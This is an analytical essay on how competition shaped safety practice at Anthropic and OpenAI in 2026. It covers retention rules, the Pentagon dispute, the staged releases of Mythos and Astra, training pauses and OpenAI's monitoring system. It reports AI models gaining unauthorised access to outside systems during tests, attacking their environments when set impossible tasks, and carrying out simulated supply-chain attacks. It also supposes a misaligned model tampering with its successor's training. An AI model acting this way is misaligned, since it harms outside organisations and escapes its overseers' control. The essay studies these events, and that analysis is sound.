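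Some customers supported the rule at first. An early copy of Anthropic's announcement included endorsements from the heads of security at the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks. But the objections came from larger parts of the market. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that privacy obligations had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them. For most of these customers, the problem was that the safeguard, under the June rule, conflicted with their legal duties to their own clients. They were not asking for an unsafe model.

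In a risk report that August, Anthropic called its data retention rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but expected it to be unpopular and to threaten the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the next week, on 19 August, that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns of misuse without giving the company access to customers' prompts. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the threat, and one of its managers gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But OpenAI's system would preserve zero retention, which is what Anthropic's unhappy customers wanted.

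By 2 September Anthropic had announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to arrive in phases that autumn, and had restored zero data retention for eligible customers in the meantime.

| | Rule of June 2026 | Interim arrangement | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data stays | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Nowhere, once processed | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
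| Who reviews suspicious activity across requests | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Nobody, because the data is gone | The customer's own staff, after automatic screening |

The final system is less of a retreat than the headlines suggested. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, as Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud* points out, but they can store it themselves. Automatic systems still search it for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords. Warnings go to the customer's own staff, which is useful if the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose password has been stolen. The arrangement looks weaker if the customer, or somebody senior there, is the attacker. An attack spread across several companies might also be harder to recognise if each company reviews only its own part. Large banks are unlikely to run hacking campaigns,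 so this may matter little for the first customers and more if Anthropic extends the system widely.

The interim arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic had argued that checking each request separately and then discarding it was not enough for models this capable, yet it let eligible customers use those models that way for months before the replacement was ready. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, describes the reversal in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) as a case of safety policy giving way to competitive pressure.

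The timing only partly supports that reading. Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, and according to Techzine the company had been revising the rule for several months. A source told Bloomberg the work had begun before customers complained. If so, OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted the new design, though it may well have hurried the decision to restore zero retention before the design was finished.

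Competition arguably produced a better safeguard in the end, because both companies found ways to monitor misuse that their customers could accept. This reduced the penalty for caution shown in the earlier two-company table. But Anthropic could not hold the stricter position alone for even three months. When customers dislike a safeguard, a rival that offers a gentler one limits how strict the other companies can be.

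### How businesses choose, and what Anthropic told investors

Good research on how businesses choose between AI models is scarce, and much of the published survey evidence comes from companies with something to sell. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum Group, reports the firm's survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026. In it, 55% named reliability and hallucination as a leading obstacle to using generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. These answers fit the cases well, since both concern harm to the buyer. But respondents were describing what made AI hard to adopt, not how they chose between suppliers or whether they would pay extra for a safer model.

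How much customers pay and how easily they can leave are better evidence of their power. Anthropic disclosed much of this on 26 October 2026, in the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment for future years, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing power for years ahead, whether or not it uses the capacity. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year also came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both investors in Anthropic and competitors. Anthropic therefore has to listen quickly when large customers object to a safeguard.

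Even so, nobody can say how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic discussed the problem in the filing. He lists it as one reason revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible summer lull. Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable 5 entirely for a time because of an American export-control order, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

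Anthropic presented safety to investors partly as its purpose. It describes itself on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. The founders will keep 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so new investors could not easily force them to drop an expensive safeguard. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect its willingness to give up profit for safety to appeal much to investors.

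The drawbacks of safety are easier to find in the filing. Anthropic warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Some of this is routine, because lawyers list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Because the list covers only risks, it makes safety look more like a drawback than a benefit.

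Fried reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, because it helps competitors catch up. Enforcing the rules against other violations means turning away paying customers, and most of the people this protects pay Anthropic nothing.

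In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic told investors a great deal about dangers to their money and little about dangers to everyone else. He argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, written for the public. A securities filing exists to inform investors, so Anthropic is hardly to blame for its focus. But customers overlook the same dangers, and they have no comparable document to inform them. They notice and complain about wrong answers, programs that don't work, refused questions and threats to their confidential data. They are slow to notice flattery, and some are disappointed when it is removed.

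Customers have little chance of noticing that somebody else has used the same model to plan an attack. Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophe caused by AI might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. No customer's bill will reflect spillover harm that large. Customers also can't see what happens inside the company, where Claude writes a large and growing share of the code and does more and more of the research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour there could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Customers would find out about such a weakness only after it had reached a model on sale, if at all.

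## The Pentagon dispute of February 2026 and its effect on reputation

Customers seldom notice safeguards that mainly protect other people, but many did in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude without two restrictions. The department dropped the company and then blacklisted it. The day after the break, Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. If reputation can push AI developers towards caution, it should have done so here, because Anthropic's stand was expensive, public and easy to understand.

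### What Anthropic refused

The military's classified systems relied on Claude alone, partly through the data company Palantir. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic thought AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

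In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, he met Dario Amodei and demanded that the company accept the new term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Anonymous sources in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* said the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk data on American citizens, including their locations, browsing histories and card payments.

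Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February, and President Trump ordered a government-wide ban on its products. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported that defence contractors had to certify that they were not using it in their Pentagon work.

Emil Michael, the official who made the department's case, feared that Anthropic might interfere with software the military depended on. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Michael's worry is reasonable for a military buyer and a good reason to find another supplier. But the department also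 tried to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic, which it didn't need to do to change suppliers.

### What OpenAI and others agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems hours after the government acted. Sam Altman had signalled solidarity with Anthropic days earlier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the deal excluded mass surveillance and the direct control of autonomous weapons.

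These sound like Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI said it had sought similar protections. The contracts differ on uses that are legal but objectionable, which Anthropic's banned outright. If the law lets officials buy and search millions of people's location records, an "all lawful purposes" clause lets them use the model to do it, unless an exclusion clearly covers that case. Critics told Axios that OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

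By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success. He also concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on one model. A buyer with several suppliers can much more easily reject any one company's conditions.

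Anthropic's rivals therefore took the work. OpenAI still felt it had to claim the same protections, which was a small success for Anthropic's example. A race to the top would have required OpenAI, Google and xAI all to insist on Anthropic's wording, so that the Pentagon had to accept it or do without the leading American models.

### Where the dispute stands

Two courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

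The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under this law. It reasoned instead that the company could deny the military some of Claude's functions, because it shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. All AI developers shape their models this way, so the reasoning could apply to any of them. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

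On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former US officials from both parties. In a brief that Vincent described in an October article, the officials argued that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

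Until then the designation stands, and it probably influences other developers more than the lost contract does. A rival considering copying Anthropic's limits has to expect to lose a customer and to receive a label that drives other customers away.

### How the public responded

The best figures on the public's reaction come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that on Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's American downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on Monday 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people were signing up each day that week.

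A large percentage increase in uninstalls can still involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday. But they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably normal for a weekend. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

ChatGPT regained first place in the App Store within about two weeks, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash "short-lived". But Claude kept growing after the March spike. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported an analysis of card payments by about 28 million Americans, in which the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May.

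It is hard to tell how much of this growth the dispute caused. Claude ranked 124th in the American App Store on 28 January and first reached the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. By 22 February it had slipped to more than 20 places below the top. The dispute therefore explains the final jump quite well but not the earlier climb. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, a period mostly before the blacklisting, and also credits new products and viral marketing.

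Most of Claude's new users did not abandon ChatGPT either. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's daily mobile users in the United States had grown twelvefold since the start of the year, while ChatGPT's had fallen by 12%. But 65.8% of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. ChatGPT was already losing market share before the dispute. Apptopia had earlier reported that ChatGPT's share of daily American users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%.

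OpenAI therefore had a bad week and lost a modest number of users, but there is little sign that the dispute did lasting damage. A company in its position could reasonably decide that the contract was worth the trouble.

### What Anthropic lost

The contract was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would need about 830,000 people to pay $20 a month for a year to bring in the same amount. That seems achievable for an app with millions of new users, although most of them presumably paid nothing.

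The blacklisting threatened far more than the contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes court filings in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue was at risk from Pentagon work alone, and that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions". Replacing even $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers paying $20 a month for a year.

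Some private customers did pull back. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reported that Anthropic's lawyer told Judge Lin that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing. One financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million one, explicitly because of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, a design software maker that builds on Claude, warned its investors in May that the dispute might harm its own sales to the government.

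Anthropic was trying to prove harm in court, so its estimates are probably high. Judge Lin also blocked many of the government's measures in March, before they could do their full damage. By June, according to Particle News, the company's annualised revenue had risen to $47 billion, from about $14 billion in February. This growth shows that the company could afford its stand, although revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, and Anthropic still said in September that it had lost billions of dollars in business. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived such a dispute.

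The business customers who left were worried about what the government might do to companies that used Claude. They don't seem to have objected to Anthropic's limits, which hardly affected them. A developer can therefore lose customers because of its safety practices even when those customers don't object to the practices.

### Safety or politics

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge in downloads as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be more compatible than critics had assumed. That conclusion depends on the new users' motives, and several are possible.

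Some of them probably did care about the two limits. Mass surveillance of Americans would affect American users directly, so a limit on it had an appeal that a biology filter lacks. But the public learned of the limits through Anthropic's fight with the Trump administration. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" on the day of the break, which must have made the company more appealing to many of his opponents. Others admired the defiance itself. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government for its ethics and its business choices.

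Two other events suggest that politics or publicity mattered more than safety. Anthropic had dropped its most demanding safety promise in the same week, and this did not visibly slow downloads. Then in June the government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a disputed jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The Next Web found that the clash seemed to have helped consumer adoption, as it had in March, though a public that rewarded safety might have been alarmed.

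Reputation does put pressure on AI companies, but this pressure seems to arise from conflicts that people can follow. A secretary of defence issuing an ultimatum with a deadline makes a much better story than an extra month of testing, so a company that skips the month will seldom face a boycott.

### Recruits and employees

Amodei gives recruitment so much weight partly because AI researchers can judge a safety practice much better than the public can. His account depends on recruits telling the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice.

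The Pentagon dispute produced some evidence that rivals' employees cared. S&P Global reported that dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The OpenAI staff were publicly supporting the company whose work their employer had just taken over. But they warned in the brief that the designation set a dangerous precedent for the American technology sector, which they could believe without wanting their own employers to adopt Anthropic's limits. Microsoft also filed a brief, mainly about contractors' compliance costs. The employees' support did not stop OpenAI from supplying the Pentagon.

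Safety researchers had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for years before the dispute. Anthropic's founders did so in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, publicly complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. But Steven Adler left OpenAI and became an independent critic, Zarkesh resigned from Anthropic, and some researchers have left the industry in protest at its pace.

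When researchers move to a rival, as Leike did, the company they leave can also become less careful. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers would object to a military contract. If 20 of them join a rival, the share who object falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80), and managers face less resistance. For Amodei's mechanism to work, the developer must want those 20 people back badly enough to change its terms. If it can replace them with equally good researchers who have no objection, recruitment merely sorts careful people into one company and less careful people into others.

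Which effect is stronger probably depends on how scarce the researchers are. A company may change a policy to keep one of the very few people who can lead a frontier project, but it has less reason to do so for an engineer it can replace in a month. Anthropic could test Amodei's account by publishing how many recruits named each practice, which companies they had turned down, and what those companies changed afterwards.

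## Holding back Mythos and Astra

Delaying a finished model is one of the most expensive precautions a developer can take, because it loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic restricted Mythos in the spring, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August.

| | Mythos | Astra |
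|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 7 April | 7 August |
| First customers or partners | 7 April (about 50 organisations) | 3 September (a limited group of organisations) |
| General release | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Planned for the days after 3 September |
| Time from warning to general release | 9 weeks | About 4 weeks |

### Anthropic's staged release of Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a version called Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

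A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters on hacking and biology. Only approved defenders got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filters.

Anthropic changed its position quickly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its update from 22 May, said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. Anthropic said that its filters had improved and that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any forbidden request. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

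Anthropic also admitted that it had made the filters too broad in order to release the model sooner. The hurry made the safeguards stricter, although commercial pressure is usually expected to weaken them. The broad filters made the model less useful to legitimate users.

The US government was less satisfied. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack, and on 12 June the government issued the export-control order that took both models offline. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could have found the same flaw. It added more filters, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

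Amodei may be right that Anthropic lost much of its lead by delaying, but caution was not the only reason for the delay. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity.

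Anthropic's own staff could use the model while the company withheld it from customers. A developer that does this loses revenue, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. The delay therefore probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research.

### How soon others caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, but OpenAI took only a few weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten, and no earlier model had completed it.

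Ten attempts are too few to distinguish two successes from three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also points out that the simulated network had no active defences. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Anthropic therefore probably kept some lead, though a much smaller one than it had forecast.

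OpenAI did not copy the restricted release. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, security expert Schneier (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model performed just as well with more guidance from its user. OpenAI relied on strict filters for the public and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so if either company followed the other in this, it was Anthropic.

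Other developers kept releasing models too. By September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was describing OpenAI as slower than its rivals and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. By October, six months after Mythos was announced, China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it. Six months was at the short end of Anthropic's forecast.

These dates show that one company can achieve only so much by waiting. Anthropic could delay its own contribution to the danger, but it could not keep the ability scarce for long. The delay was useful mainly if defenders used the time to prepare.

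### What defenders gained

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious.

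Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had by then fixed 75, or about 14%, of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The count was early, and Anthropic thinks it missed some fixes. Still, volunteers with a long queue of repairs could have used more time before Anthropic released Fable 5, which came only 63 days after it announced Glasswing. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

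Some of the benefit didn't require holding anything back. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. They were faster than the open-source projects largely because they could change their code without waiting for volunteers.

Unlike most of the safety practices companies compete on, Glasswing works even if nobody copies it. A flaw that Mozilla has fixed stays fixed when a less careful company releases its next model. In the earlier two-company table, a cautious company got little from acting alone. Glasswing at least leaves the public better protected, although the company still bears the cost.

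### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its scaling policy, reserves the rating "Critical" for the most dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

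OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forkast quotes Sam Altman telling TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

OpenAI restarted the large run fairly soon, on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it gave Astra to a limited group of organisations, and it planned to reach paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). The most advanced hacking functions would be limited at first to a small group of testers, and then to approved defenders.

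The first release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. The pause in training may slow later models more than it slowed Astra.

The best public figure for the burden of caution is OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automatic investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

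The percentage applies only to the work being monitored, so Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work takes up 30% of a developer's computing power, monitoring adds 6% to the total. That is still a large expense for a company that spends billions on computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. When Astra came out, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of the model with outside tools, again at "significant compute cost".

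OpenAI's tests suggest the work improved the model. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test built around jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did.

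But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared components that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results can be true. A developer that decides when to end its own pause is likely to test most thoroughly for the failures it already knows about.

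### What made OpenAI cautious

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during testing. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI cited both this incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as its two reasons for slowing down.

The incident is the best explanation for the pause in training. OpenAI started restricting its models' access to tools immediately afterwards, before its evaluations raised concerns about Astra. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what that model could do. Any developer might have tightened its controls after such an embarrassment, whatever its rivals were doing.

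The rating explains the delay to Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. If Anthropic's example helped bring about that framework in 2023, it was still influencing OpenAI almost three years later, when following the policy had become expensive. This is probably the episode's best evidence for a race to the top, although Anthropic had by then withdrawn its own promise to pause.

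The government's role is harder to judge. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, and the federal review of new models was voluntary and unfinished. But OpenAI had just watched the government keep a rival's best model off the market for nearly three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company about to release a stronger model would reasonably prefer a delay it controlled to one the government imposed. That probably encouraged OpenAI to release Astra in stages, though the company did not give it as a reason.

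Competition gave OpenAI reasons both to release Astra and to hold it back. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI charged the same price for Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Each week of delay gave customers a reason to choose Anthropic. But Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, which quotes him, lists several senior people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. This is the pressure that Amodei describes, but Freedman is an outsider and people leave companies for many reasons.

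The incident and the framework therefore deserve most of the credit for the caution, though rivalry may have had more influence on how long it lasted. A two-week pause fits well with Nolan's (2026) description, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, of two companies that seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

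### Anthropic's argument that it needed no pause

Axios presented the episode as a reversal of roles. Anthropic had built its reputation on being the more cautious company, but now OpenAI was the one stopping work. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report arguing that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in the report.

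According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic was less sure of this assessment than of earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

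Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but this was hardly a sacrifice. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't plan to sell, and its staff were using this one "heavily" for coding and other work. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't address harm the model might do inside the company, and it may speed up development of the next model.

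The contrast with OpenAI then weakened considerably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discussed the unauthorised actions its models had taken during cybersecurity tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in response. Given those dates, the pause was probably already under way when Anthropic published its risk report. Both companies stopped some work and continued the rest, though for a time OpenAI was more open about it.

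If so, Anthropic can't have paused because OpenAI announced a pause, although the announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its own pause. The companies also took similar precautions. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape or exploit its test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had been moving engineers from products to security since April, about 150 in all.

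The clearest case of one company influencing the other came earlier and involved no pause. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic started searching the records of its own tests two days later and found unauthorised access dating back to April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing suggested the company would have found these cases by itself. The complaint is fair, but it also shows how valuable OpenAI's disclosure was, since Anthropic learned from it where to look.

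Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. This is a problem for the August report, because refusing to pause is reasonable only if a developer can trust its tests to detect when a pause is needed.

### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would also rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, when dangers such as models breaking into real companies were still theoretical. The company wanted the new version to cover training as well as release, and to combine monitoring, security and alignment. It gave no date for the rewrite.

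OpenAI has good reasons for the change. The July incident happened during testing, and a policy that mainly governs release would catch such a danger too late. But OpenAI is rewriting its highest threshold just after a model reached it for the first time, and Anthropic's record shows that companies can weaken their promises at that point. OpenAI had already made its rules more flexible. Its 2023 framework set a fixed limit on the danger remaining after safeguards, while the standard for Astra was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which leaves much more to the company's judgement.

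Steven Adler, who now helps run an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that were "predictable" and that outsiders could verify, as well as stronger controls to prevent incidents. Predictability also matters for competition, because a rival that knew in advance which test result would make OpenAI stop, and for how long, could plan to do the same. But nobody outside the company could have worked out from its published rules that a Critical rating would mean a wait of about four weeks.

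By September, OpenAI wanted the law to make some of its new precautions compulsory for all developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, set out the company's view that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. Lehane also said the company now supported some Californian bills it had not previously endorsed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules, because without them a rival could skip the monitoring and save the extra 20%.

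## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, outsiders had to rely on each company's account of what it had stopped and why. In September both companies promised to let outsiders check through embedded evaluators, who are assessors from other organisations working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI made its promise on the same day as Anthropic and in similar terms, but it later gave its evaluators much narrower access.

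### What evaluators can see from inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing finished models misses much of the danger.

Some of the most serious risks arise inside the company, often long before a model is released. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training or launch itself on the company's computers without permission. An evaluator who tested only released models would never have seen Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

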